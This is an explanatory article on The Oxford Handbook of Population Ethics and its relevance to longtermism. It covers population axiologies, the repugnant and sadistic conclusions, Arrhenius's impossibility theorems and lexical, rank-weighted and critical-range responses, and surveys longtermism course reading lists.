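# The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics (2022) and its bearing on longtermism

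## The handbook, the problems it addresses and who reads it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. Such choices include having a child, setting a climate policy and deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction. Oxford University Press published *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, a 648-page collection of research essays on the subject, in spring 2022. Its editors, Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist, Tim Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, all work at or with the Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm that Arrhenius directs.

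Population ethics is a young field. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a passage that the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) reprinted, writes that the early utilitarians and their critics discussed the topic only briefly and that it got sporadic attention after them. He places the turning point in 1984, when the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons*.

Arrhenius gives a similar account in the Institute for Futures Studies' interview with the editors, *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. Until the 1970s, he says, philosophers and economists mostly argued about how to divide a society's benefits and burdens ("the cake") and took the number of people sharing them as fixed. But what we do now affects how many people there will be, and also which people, because under different policies different couples meet and have children. Arrhenius thinks this upset all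 the classical theories in moral and political philosophy and in economics.

### What is in the book

The handbook opens with an introduction by its editors, Arrhenius and colleagues, followed by 26 chapters in three parts. Part I, "Ways Out of the Paradoxes", has six chapters on the field's standard puzzles and possible responses to them. These include Ruth Chang's "How Not to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion" and Walter Bossert's chapter on critical-level principles. Wlodek Rabinowicz reinterprets the intuition that adding a happy person to the world is neutral, and John Broome replies to him in the next chapter.

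The ten chapters of Part II, "Philosophical and Methodological Assumptions", concern the premises behind the puzzles. Arrhenius writes on population paradoxes without transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y, it is also better than anything worse than Y. Teruji Thomas writes on separability, and Ralf Bader on person-affecting utilitarianism.

Part III, "Applications", has another ten chapters. Broome writes about climate change and Hilary Greaves about optimum population size. Sarah Conly argues that although no single child causes the damage of overpopulation, we share a responsibility to prevent it, so states can be justified in taking some measures to keep people from having many children. Gosseries and Meijers (2022), in *Animal Population Ethics*, conclude that once we stop favouring our own species, the ethics of animal populations does not differ significantly from that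 of human populations.

None of the 26 titles contains the word "extinction", "existential" or "longtermism". In the book's description, Arrhenius and colleagues single out climate, health, population control and taxation as practical topics. They also promise guidance to policy-makers, but Finneron-Burns says in the interview that some chapters draw out implications without endorsing any policy.

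Arrhenius says that an anthology like the handbook has no coherent message, and that anyone who really wants to know the field should first read Part Four of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, then turn to the handbook for "the frontiers of research". Finneron-Burns also recommends Parfit, and thinks reading him requires no background. For complete beginners, she also suggests the handbook's introduction and some chapters from Part III. Campbell, one of the handbook's editors, also co-edited *Ethics and Existence*, a collection of 20 new articles on Parfit's questions, which the institute describes in *New book to further the legacy of Derek Parfit*.

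### Ranking populations

When Arrhenius was writing his doctoral thesis, many people associated population ethics with China's one-child policy. He separates two questions that this association mixes up: whether it would be better if more or fewer people lived, and what anyone may do to bring that about. The first belongs to population axiology. A population axiology is a theory of when one population is better than another, given the number of lives and their welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Zero welfare is neutral, and positive welfare means a life worth living. A "population" here is everyone who ever lives, not just the people alive at one time.

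Comparing two imaginary populations is enough to distinguish the main theories. Population A has 1,000 people, each with welfare 100. Population Z has 200,000 people, each with welfare 1, which means a life barely worth living. The formulas below come from Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of their online textbook on utilitarianism. N is the number of people and Q is their average welfare.

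| Theory | Value of a population | A | Z | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | N × Q | 100,000 | 200,000 | Z |
| Average view | Q | 100 | 1 | A |
| Critical-level view, with level 5 | N × (Q − 5) | 95,000 | −800,000 | A |

On the total view, the better population is the one with the larger sum of welfare, whether that welfare goes to people who would exist anyway or to new ones. Creating a person with welfare 100 is therefore slightly better than raising an existing person from 1 to 100, because the first adds 100 to the sum and the second adds only 99.

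On the average view, the better population is the one with the higher welfare per person, regardless of its size. A world with a single ecstatic inhabitant is then better than a world of ten billion people who are all very slightly less ecstatic.

On a critical-level view, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level above zero, here 5. (With the level at zero, this is the total view.) Each of the 200,000 people in Z falls 4 short of the level, so Z's value is minus 800,000. This result is uncomfortable because it implies that the world would have been better with nobody in it, even though everyone in Z has a life that is good for them.

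Person-affecting views don't fit in the table because its numbers alone are not enough to apply them. On these views, outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people, so creating a happy person is usually no improvement in itself. Chappell and colleagues build the standard version from two principles. First, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Second, a person's welfare in a world where they exist cannot be compared with their never existing.

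If A and Z have no members in common, no one is better or worse off in either, so neither population is better. If the 1,000 people in A are also in Z, along with 199,000 others, then A is better. Those 1,000 drop from 100 in A to 1 in Z, and the others don't count as better off in Z because they don't exist in A.

Applied strictly, the two principles also imply that creating a person who will suffer without relief makes nothing worse, which hardly anyone accepts. Many defenders of person-affecting views therefore hold the procreative asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people with negative welfare but not good to create people with positive welfare. Philosophers have struggled to find a principled reason for treating the two cases differently.

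### The three problems in brief

The total view's verdict on A and Z is an instance of the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit made famous: for any population with very high welfare, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. If N people have welfare Q, then M people at any positive welfare e, however small, have a larger total once M exceeds N × Q / e. For example, if A had ten billion people at welfare 100, any population of more than a trillion people at welfare 1 would have a larger total. Chappell and colleagues point out that the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had arguably noticed this implication before Parfit.

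In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue that the problem extends well beyond total utilitarians, to moral theories that give welfare some weight along with other things. They add that theories which avoid the conclusion tend to have other implications that are just as hard to accept, and a series of impossibility theorems supports this claim.

The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying who is wronged by a choice that also determines who will exist. In the interview, Arrhenius compares two futures with the same number of people, who have fantastic lives in one and, because we wasted resources, lives barely worth living in the other. The two futures contain different people, since the policies that led to each changed who met whom. Most of us think the waste was seriously wrong. But John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, on which people may do as they like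 so long as they harm no one, seems to permit it, because the people in the poor future would otherwise not have existed and their lives are worth living.

The total and average views handle this case easily, because they always agree when numbers are equal and both rank the good future first. It is harder for person-affecting views and for much everyday moral thinking in which a wrong needs a victim. Finneron-Burns applies the problem to climate change. If creating someone with a barely worthwhile life doesn't harm them, people born into a badly warmed world seem to have no complaint, because serious mitigation would have produced other people in their place. She calls this position controversial and says the handbook's contributors disagree about the underlying question of whether bringing someone into existence with a life that is good overall benefits them, harms them if parts of it are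 bad, or does neither.

Separability, which is less well known outside philosophy, is the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. Suppose a couple, whose own welfare we will ignore, is deciding whether to have a child who would have welfare 50, and the only other people who ever live are 1,000 people in the distant past. However well those people lived, the child adds 50 on the total view and 45 on the critical-level view. On the average view, the change is (50 − Q) / 1,001, where Q is the average welfare of the 1,000. If Q is 100, the child makes the world slightly worse, and if Q is 10, slightly better. A couple who accepted the average view would therefore need to know how well people lived in the distant past before deciding, which strikes many people as absurd. Separability matters a great deal for judgements about the far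 future, since without it the value of adding future people can depend on how well everyone before them lived.

### Longtermism and the end of humanity

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our acts on the far future are typically decisive for what we should do now. This is close to the wording in *Global Priorities Research*, a graduate syllabus from the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford institute that did much to develop the idea. Others define it more loosely. *Longtermism*, D'Alessandro's (2022) syllabus for a course at LMU Munich, requires only that the distant future matters morally and that we have a pressing responsibility to see that it goes well. Most population axiologies are compatible with this looser definition. The stronger one requires more, because far-future effects will usually outweigh near ones only if the lives of people who don't exist yet count for a lot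 morally.

Much of the longtermist literature is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are common examples. MacAskill calls population ethics "crucial for longtermism" because it greatly affects how bad the end of civilisation would be.

Suppose that human survival would bring another million lives at welfare 50. On the total view, extinction would lose 50 million units of welfare, in addition to its effects on people alive at the time. On the critical-level view with level 5, it would lose 45 million. On a strict person-affecting view, the missing lives would not count as a loss.

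In the interview, Finneron-Burns, one of the handbook's editors, observes that someone who thinks never coming into existence harms nobody, and who sees no impersonal value in human lives, might have to accept that letting humanity die out is permissible. Arrhenius, her co-editor, replies that this is "a rather controversial view."

### What longtermism courses assign

University reading lists provide little evidence that the handbook is foundational reading for longtermists. One might expect it to be, since it is the most comprehensive reference work on population ethics, which matters so much to them. Reading lists are a reasonable place to check because teachers have to decide what students should read first.

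Besides D'Alessandro's course and the graduate syllabus, the lists below include the October 2022 version of the Global Priorities Institute's undergraduate syllabus, *Foundational Issues in Effective Altruism*; Nebel's undated graduate seminar, *Seminar on Longtermism*; and an undergraduate seminar that Adam Elga and a colleague taught at Princeton in fall 2023. The Princeton entry follows the instructors' posted reading list, which differed a little from their final syllabus.

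| Course | Required reading on population ethics | Handbook chapters |
|---|---|---|
| LMU Munich, summer 2022 | Parfit on the non-identity problem and the repugnant conclusion; Harman, "Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?"; Greaves, "Population Axiology" | None |
| Global Priorities Institute, graduate | Parfit, chapter 16 of *Reasons and Persons*; Finneron-Burns, "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?"; Greaves, "Population Axiology"; Frick, "On the Survival of Humanity" | None |
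| Global Priorities Institute, undergraduate, October 2022 | Greaves, "Population Axiology"; Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste" | None |
| Princeton, fall 2023 (introductory week) | Parfit, sections of *Reasons and Persons* and of "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" | None |
| Nebel's seminar, undated | Parfit, chapters 16 and 17; two papers by Frick; Thomas on the asymmetry; Greaves, "Population Axiology"; Tarsney and Thomas, "Non-additive Axiologies in Large Worlds" | None |

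Parfit and "Population Axiology", a 15-page survey by Greaves (2017), are each required on four of these five lists and optional on the fifth. The Munich and Princeton courses also spend a week each on AI, with required readings by Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith, among others. A sixth course, Timmerman's (2023) *PHI 3911 Longtermism* at Seton Hall University, works through MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and has no handbook chapter either.

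Timing partly explains this. The Munich term had begun by mid-May 2022, within weeks of the handbook's publication, so D'Alessandro could hardly have built a course on it. Timing is a weaker explanation for the others. Both Global Priorities Institute syllabuses include readings from 2022, among them *What We Owe the Future*. The Princeton instructors listed a 2022 essay by Jeff McMahan, "Creating People and Saving People", but not his chapter in the handbook, "Having Children and Saving Lives".

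Longtermism students do read the handbook's editors and contributors, but in other works, which the tally of chapters leaves out. Greaves, Harman, Thomas and McMahan all wrote chapters for it, and Finneron-Burns's 2017 paper on extinction is required in Munich and on the institute's graduate syllabus. Before the handbook existed, Greaves assigned a chapter of an unpublished book manuscript by Arrhenius in *Week 3*, a reading list for an Oxford class.

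The older texts are also more practical for a teacher with one or two weeks for population ethics, who needs a short survey and a classic. The handbook's editors tell newcomers to start with Parfit. It is more surprising that none of these lists includes the handbook's introduction, which the editors wrote for this audience.

Lund University in Sweden lists handbook chapters as course reading for autumn 2025, in *Kurslitteratur för påbyggnadskurserna* (2025), and for autumn 2026, in *Litteraturlista FPRM10 och FPRM20 HT2026* (2025). Students who choose the population ethics module read either a selection of handbook chapters agreed with the examiner or Broome's *Weighing Lives* with some articles, and then write a 7,000-word report. The module is part of a general advanced course in practical philosophy, which also has modules on metaethics, rights and exploitation, so the lists are evidence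 that philosophers teach from the book, but not that longtermists do.

Judging by these six courses, *Reasons and Persons* and Greaves's survey are the foundational texts on population ethics for longtermism courses, and the handbook is not. But the sample is small: the web page *Courses on longtermism* lists 14 courses on longtermism and related topics, at Yale, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, and most of them are not among the six. None of the six is dated later than 2023, so a newer longtermism course may well use the handbook.

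## Why no theory of population satisfies every intuition

The total, average and critical-level views all have implications that most people find hard to accept. An impossibility theorem is meant to show that a new theory won't solve this problem, by proving that no theory can satisfy all of a few conditions that each look plausible. In his handbook chapter, *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) tests two popular ways of escaping such theorems and concludes that neither works.

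### Three conditions and a contradiction

Arrhenius works with a simple theorem, a variant of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, because his stronger ones are much harder to follow. It has three conditions, all of which assume that nothing but welfare is at stake:

- Dominance Addition: replacing a population with an equally large one in which everyone is better off, and adding any number of people with positive welfare, makes things better.
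- Non-Anti Egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, a perfectly equal one is better than an unequal one with lower average welfare.
- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is better than any population, however large, in which everyone has very low positive welfare.

Anyone who accepts Quality rejects the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius draws the populations as blocks in a diagram, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

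| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A′ with B | 1,000 at 101 and 200,000 at 1 | 301,000 | about 1.5 |
| C | 201,000 at 2 | 402,000 | 2 |

By Dominance Addition, A′ with B is better than A, because the 1,000 people in A′ each have a welfare of 101 instead of 100 and the 200,000 in B have lives worth living. By Non-Anti Egalitarianism, C is better than A′ with B, because it has the same number of people, all equally well off, and a higher average welfare. If "better than" is transitive, C is therefore better than A. But by Quality, A is better than C.

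Nothing hangs on these particular numbers. If 1,000 people at 100 aren't excellent enough for Quality, we can choose a larger or happier A and then enlarge B until C has the higher average. (Here, B needs more than 99,000 people.)

Each theory in the earlier comparison violates one of the conditions. The total view violates Quality because it ranks C above A. The average view violates Dominance Addition because it ranks A′ with B below A. The critical-level view with level 5 also violates Dominance Addition, since it gives A a value of 95,000 and A′ with B a value of −704,000.

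### Giving up transitivity

Some philosophers respond that "better than" is not transitive. Stuart Rachels imagines a series of painful experiences: a year of the worst torture possible, then two years of slightly milder torture, then four years of suffering slightly milder again, and so on. Each seems worse than the one before, since it lasts twice as long and hurts almost as much. After enough steps the pain is trivial, though it lasts immensely long, and many people think the year of torture is worse.

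Larry Temkin argued in 1987 that the Mere Addition Paradox also gives us reason to doubt transitivity. Reviewing Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut identifies trade-offs between quality and quantity as its main theme. The bookseller Ex Libris lists Temkin's handbook chapter, which comes just before Arrhenius's, as "Population Ethics: Lessons Learned, Some Implications, and Problems Remaining".

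*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), a paper that encodes the paradox in formal logic, presents Temkin's proposal as a way to block the repugnant conclusion. It does so because, without transitivity, nobody has to infer that C is better than A. But the three original judgements still form a circle, which makes it hard to choose. Temkin acknowledged in 1996, in a remark Arrhenius quotes, that there might be "no rational basis for choosing between virtually any alternatives".

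Under act-consequentialism, an act is wrong unless its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. If the outcomes are ranked in a circle, each is worse than some other, so every choice is wrong. Arrhenius rejects the reply that such cases are simply moral dilemmas, because he thinks it must at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. He also rejects the rule that no act is wrong when none is right. Suppose we add an option in which everyone has a very bad life. Choosing it would clearly be wrong, but the rule implies that it wouldn't be.

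His more general argument replaces transitivity with Maximality, the assumption that in any set of populations, at least one is not worse than any other. The three conditions imply that A is worse than A′ with B, A′ with B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Every population in the set is then worse than another, so the conditions conflict with Maximality.

How much this achieves depends on why someone gave up transitivity. Maximality rules out any circle at the top of a ranking, so a philosopher who believes that these three populations form one will deny Maximality too, as Arrhenius acknowledges. That philosopher must then accept that, in some situations, whatever population we pick, we could have picked a clearly better one.

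### From what is better to what we ought to choose

The other response is to stop ranking populations and ask only what someone ought to choose. David Boonin thinks that the paradox about goodness has no satisfying solution, but that we can solve the matching paradox about what we ought to do, and that this makes the first paradox morally unimportant.

Suppose that we may choose A′ with B when the only alternative is A, ought to choose C over A′ with B, and ought to choose A over C. When all three are available, we ought to choose A. These judgements are consistent, because whether an act is permissible can depend on what else the agent could do. In Parfit's example, a woman can have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and either seems permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability seems wrong, although having no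 child is still fine.

Parfit objected to Boonin that the most straightforward reason for choosing A over C is that A is better, which brings back the original paradox. Arrhenius sides with Boonin, arguing that the reason for choosing A could simply be that everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in C has a life barely worth living.

But he still thinks the paradox returns. He writes conditions that already allow for the other options, in the form "if choosing X is wrong in this situation, so is choosing Y". Suppose George and Tony equally need help with their gardens on Sunday, and you have no other reason to favour either. If helping Tony is wrong, say because you promised to help your aunt, then helping George is wrong too.

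Now add an option D, with 201,000 people at 3, and suppose that nothing else is available.

1. Choosing C is wrong, because D has the same number of people and all of them are better off. Arrhenius calls this condition Normative Egalitarian Dominance.
2. Choosing A′ with B is wrong. C is perfectly equal, the same size and higher on average, so if choosing C is wrong, choosing A′ with B is too.
3. Choosing A is wrong. Everyone in A′ is better off than everyone in A, and the people in B have lives worth living, so if choosing A′ with B is wrong, choosing A is too.
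4. Choosing D is wrong. Everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in D has very low welfare, so if choosing A is wrong, choosing D is too.

Every available act is then wrong, which contradicts the requirement that an agent can always avoid acting wrongly. None of the steps involves the claim that one population is better than another.

### Doubts about Dominance Addition

Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. It uses the normative version of Dominance Addition, and Parfit's example is a counterexample to that principle, as Arrhenius acknowledges in a note. Suppose the woman would be better off with a child. Having the child with the disability would then raise her welfare and add a life worth living, compared with having no child. But it would be wrong to have the child with the disability if she could have the same child without it. By the reasoning in step 3, having no child would also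 be wrong, which is implausible.

The original condition, about what is better, can also be questioned. Unlike A, which has no inequality, A′ with B has a great deal, and someone might think that the people in B deserve better lives than they get. An objector can therefore say that the condition is false and so there is no paradox.

Arrhenius agrees that Dominance Addition is "the weakest link". His reply is that he can replace it with two conditions that are much harder to deny. Roughly stated, they are:

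- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of horrible lives that it would be wrong to add if we could instead add some number of people with positive welfare.
- Non-Extreme Priority: there is some very large benefit such that it would be wrong to give one person a very small benefit when we could give the large one to a vast number of people.

He reports that combining these conditions with a version of Quality, Normative Egalitarian Dominance and a weaker egalitarian condition again leads to situations in which every act is wrong. This reply depends on theorems he proves in other work.

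Not everyone shares the intuitions behind those theorems. Knutsson thinks people disagree about whether population ethics has a satisfactory theory mainly because they start from different judgements and background ideas. Some believe that positive welfare can counterbalance other people's suffering and that a satisfactory theory must allow this. He cites Arrhenius's theorems as an example.

### The assumption that welfare has no gaps

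Arrhenius has proved six theorems about which populations are better, and he considers the sixth his strongest. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, a draft of the handbook chapter that follows Arrhenius's, argues that it too has an escape. The theorem has five conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

- Egalitarian Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
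- General Non-Extreme Priority: giving enough people very high instead of very low positive welfare is at least as good as making one person slightly better off.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss for one person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of bad lives, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
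- Weak Quality Addition: adding some excellent population is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius describes the last condition as slightly stronger than avoiding the "Very Repugnant Conclusion", which is that a population of blissful lives can be worse than one with many people in agony and a huge number whose lives are barely worth living.

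Carlson finds all five conditions very plausible and does not dispute them. Instead, he challenges the background assumption that we can get from a very high welfare level to a very low one in a finite number of small steps. Teruji Thomas, who wrote the handbook's chapter on separability, had independently criticised the same assumption.

Thomas's Oxford thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), shows why this matters with a simplified version of Arrhenius's first theorem. Suppose that a small drop in welfare is always worth accepting if enough extra people live at the lower level. If we start with 1,000 people at welfare level 100, some larger population at 99 is better, and some still larger one at 98 is better again. After 99 steps we reach the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population at 1 is better than the original 1,000 people at 100. If there is a gap on the way down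 that no small step can cross, the argument stops there.

Arrhenius thinks there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two. He considers the alternative that there is always another level in between, but doubts that welfare is so finely graded. Carlson points out other possibilities. Suppose a pair of whole numbers measures welfare and the first number takes priority. The next level above (1, 1) is (1, 2), then (1, 3), and so on without end, so no finite number of these steps reaches (2, 1).

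### How lexical views use the gap

Lexical views measure welfare with two components, so that no number of poor lives outweighs some excellent ones. Thomas labels the components "love" and "money" for vividness. The smallest amount of love is worth more than any amount of money, and money only breaks ties. To compare populations, we add up the love and the money separately and compare the totals by the same rule. Carlson calls the same theory "non-Archimedean totalism".

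Take the three populations from the paradox, writing love first and money second.

| Population | Welfare of each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at (1, 0) | (1,000, 0) |
| A′ with B | 1,000 at (1, 1) and 200,000 at (0, 1) | (1,000, 201,000) |
| C | 201,000 at (0, 2) | (0, 402,000) |

A′ with B is better than A, as Dominance Addition requires, and A is better than C, as Quality requires. These rankings don't form a cycle, because A′ with B is also better than C. This doesn't violate Non-Anti Egalitarianism, since C has the lower total once love takes priority. The ranking is transitive and separable.

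Carlson shows that a lexical view satisfies every stated condition of Arrhenius's first, fourth, fifth and sixth theorems. The view violates Inequality Aversion, a condition of the second and third theorems. Lowering some people from a very high level of welfare to a low one is acceptable under this condition if it raises enough others to that low level from an even lower one.

Both critics answer that Inequality Aversion has little to do with equality. Thomas notes that the ordinary total view satisfies it and the lexical total view doesn't, even though both add up welfare regardless of who gets it. Carlson adds that the condition isn't compelling. It implies that, in a large enough population of people with barely worthwhile lives, giving everyone one extra second of mild pleasure is at least as good as raising a great many of them to the highest welfare imaginable.

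Thomas also questions Non-Anti Egalitarianism, which many people find obvious. The condition refers to average and total welfare, so it has no definite meaning until we choose a scale for welfare. If we square every number in the original example, the ranking of individual lives stays the same, but A′ with B now has a total of 10,401,000 and C only 804,000. The condition then no longer implies that C is better. It would do so again if B had about 3.4 million people, so changing the scale doesn't solve the paradox by itself. But defenders of the condition have to say which scale is right, and why.

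Lexical views also require that gaps in welfare be plausible, and Carlson argues that they are. A life containing only two seconds of mild pleasure is slightly better than a life containing only one, and a life with three is slightly better again. But it is hard to believe that any life in this series is as good as the best life you can imagine. An excellent life may need several kinds of good, such as friendship, knowledge and purposeful activity. More of the same pleasure doesn't supply the missing kinds, and adding a new kind may always be more than a slight improvement.

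### What lexical views cost

Thornley's Oxford thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), describes a problem for lexical views. Thornley considers a sequence of lives running from wonderful to barely worth living, where each life differs from the one before only in some tiny factual way, such as one extra second of pain. A lexical view must put a break somewhere in the sequence. Given transitivity and separability, a single life just before the break is not worse than any number of lives just after it.

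If every two populations are comparable, lexical views imply that a population of one person can be better than a population of a trillion people whose lives are the same except for one more second of pain. Lexicalists can reply that the extra second greatly reduces welfare, perhaps because a life stops being meaningful at that point. Thornley thinks this reply obscures the problem without solving it, since the lives are still almost identical.

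Lexicalists can also say that the single life and the trillion lives are incommensurable, meaning that neither population is better and they aren't equally good. But then adding more lives can never make the larger population better, which is unlike familiar cases of incommensurability. Suppose one job requires 40 hours a week and another requires 39 hours and 59 minutes. If a raise can make the first job incommensurable with the second, a bigger raise can make it the better job.

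Thornley argues that the total view has a parallel problem, so he doesn't conclude that we should return to it. If we keep adding seconds of pain to a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, one of those seconds turns a good life into one that is neutral or bad. A single life before that point is better than any number of lives after it. We can avoid so sharp a boundary by saying that lives in between are neither good nor bad nor exactly neutral. But under some further assumptions, enough of these lives would be no worse than any heaven and no better than any hell. Thornley considers the two sets of implications about equally implausible.

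Risk is a more serious difficulty for lexical views. Thomas raises it against a view of Parfit's on which some number of excellent lives is better than any number of much poorer ones. One option guarantees a vast population with lives barely worth living. The other is a gamble with one chance in a trillion trillion of producing a population of excellent lives, and it otherwise produces a tenth as many barely worthwhile lives. Most people would think the gamble worse. But a lexical view that goes by expected amounts of love and money favours it, since any chance of love, however small, outweighs any amount of money.

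Thornley turns this kind of case into new impossibility theorems. Arrhenius's conditions allow large enough gains elsewhere to compensate for one person's loss of welfare, and Thornley replaces that loss with a slightly increased risk of it. These theorems don't assume that welfare falls in small steps, so they apply to lexical views too. *Population Ethics under Risk* likewise concludes that dropping the assumption of certainty does not help to avoid the impossibility results.

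In a manuscript that PhilArchive lists as citing Carlson's chapter, Steven Kerr writes that orders with gaps of the kind Carlson describes let us avoid the repugnant conclusion without sacrificing any moral intuitions. That may be true of intuitions about outcomes that are certain, but Thornley's conditions about risk are intuitive too, which is a reason to doubt Kerr's claim.

Economists have tried to resolve the conflict by giving up a different condition. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) contains a new impossibility theorem and a matching positive result. The theorem shows that no ranking that satisfies four further axioms can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion, on which adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. One of the axioms is a weakened form of the principle that adding a person with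 zero welfare changes nothing. The proof doesn't assume that all populations are comparable, so treating some as incomparable doesn't avoid the result.

The positive result omits that axiom about adding people. It shows that a ranking can then avoid both conclusions, disregard which person has which level of welfare, favor transfers from better-off to worse-off people, and count every gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement.

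## The repugnant conclusion: avoiding it, accepting it or discounting it

No theory satisfies all the conditions in these theorems, so anyone who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion has to accept something else that seems wrong. The handbook's contributors have worked on three main ways of avoiding it: critical levels, rank-dependent weights, and the claim that for some pairs of populations, neither is better.

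### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

Walter Bossert's chapter is about critical-level principles. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) states that such a principle avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if its critical level is above zero.

The trouble comes from lives that are worth living but fall below the level. Suppose the level is 5 and we have to add either one person with welfare −10 or 100 people with welfare 1. Adding the one person lowers the value of the world by 15 and adding the 100 lowers it by 400, so the view favours adding the miserable person. A theory implies this "sadistic conclusion", as Bossert and colleagues define it, if for some starting population it would be better to add only people with negative welfare than only people with positive welfare.

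*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018), a draft of their handbook chapter, describes a "very sadistic conclusion" that follows from any critical level above zero, that for any population of terrible lives, however miserable, some population of lives worth living is worse. With the level at 5, a million people at −100 have a value of −105 million, while 27 million people at 1 have a value of −108 million.

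Defenders can say the name "sadistic conclusion" is unfair, because the view never treats suffering as good. It counts both additions as losses, and many small losses can add up to more than one big one. *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* also argues that the conclusion may threaten critical-level views less than it appears to. That is more plausible when the case involves adding one unhappy person than when it involves adding a million people in agony.

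Changing the critical level doesn't solve the problem either. If the level is 5, 1,000 people at 100 are worth 95,000, so any population of more than 950,000 people at 5.1 is better. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 5.1 is. With a higher level, the lives just above it are better, but more good lives fall below it and count as losses. Thornley concludes that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

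### Weighting people by rank

Asheim and Zuber's proposal is to line everyone up from worst-off to best-off. The worst-off person's welfare counts in full, and each later person's counts for a fixed fraction β of the weight before. The person at rank r therefore has weight β to the power r − 1. (Their general formula also allows a critical level and a transformation of welfare, which the examples below leave out unless they say otherwise.)

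With β at 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their sum stays below 10 however many people there are. Any number of lives at welfare 1 therefore has a value below 10, whereas 1,000 lives at welfare 100 have a value of almost exactly 1,000. Even a single life at 100 is better than any number at 1, because its value is 100.

A β closer to 1 gives less extreme results. If β is 0.999999, 200,000 people at level 1 are better than 1,000 at level 100, but no population at level 1 is better than ten billion people at level 100. The view still avoids the repugnant conclusion, because that conclusion is a claim about every happy population, however large.

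The same limit on the weights rules out the very sadistic conclusion. Even with a critical level of 5, lives at welfare level 1 can never add up to less than −40 when β is 0.9.

But the view does imply the ordinary sadistic conclusion, even with the critical level at zero. A population of 1,000 people at 100 has a value of about 1,000. Adding one person at −1 moves everyone else one place along the line, which multiplies their weights by 0.9, and the total falls to 899. Adding 100 people at 1 moves the happy people so far along that the total falls to about 10, so on this view it is better to add the person whose life is bad.

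The view also violates separability. In the earlier example, the couple's child would have welfare 50 in a world where the only other people are 1,000 people in the distant past. If those people had welfare 100, the child lowers the total by 50. If they had welfare 10, the child comes last in the order, where the weight is so small that the child adds almost nothing. Asheim and Zuber accept that we would have to take into account the welfare of the dead and the population policies of the far future.

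Another drawback concerns people who already exist. Suppose one person is at 1, 100 people are at 500, and any number of others are at 2,000. With β at 0.9, raising the first person to 2 while lowering everyone at 2,000 to 1,000 counts as an improvement. The ranks from 102 onwards have a combined weight of about 0.00024, so the loss is 0.24 and the gain is 1. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this kind of result, which violates the General Non-Extreme Priority condition in Arrhenius's sixth theorem.

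### Neither better nor worse

Critical-range views replace the single critical level with a range, say from 0 to 10. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. One way to apply this is to repeat the critical-level calculation for every level in the range and count one population as better than another only if it scores higher at every level. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *Population ethics with thresholds*, study a wide class of such incomplete rankings and identify which of them avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

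In the earlier choice between adding one person at −10 and adding 100 people at 1, adding the 100 people is better at level 0 (100 against −10), but adding the one person is better at level 10 (−20 against −900). So neither addition is better overall, which avoids the sadistic conclusion. But adding a miserable person still isn't worse than adding 100 people with lives worth living.

Gustafsson (2020), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, describes a similar problem, the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, which is that for any population of bad lives, there is some population of good lives that it is not worse than. He defends a version of the view that avoids this conclusion by adding a fourth category, "undistinguishedness", to good, bad and neutral.

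Thornley also objects that adding blank lives, with nothing good or bad in them, can stop an otherwise good change from being an improvement. Suppose we make existing people better off by 100 in total and also create 11 people with blank lives. At level 10, those lives count as −110, so the whole change is not an improvement.

*How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (Chang, 2021), in *Ethics and Existence*, is a more optimistic counterpart to Ruth Chang's handbook chapter, "How Not to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion". It examines Parfit's continuum, a series of worlds that leads to the repugnant conclusion in small steps, like the 99 steps in Thomas's example. Chang argues that incomparability, incommensurability, indeterminacy and Parfit's own solution, "lexical imprecision", all fail to break the series in the right way.

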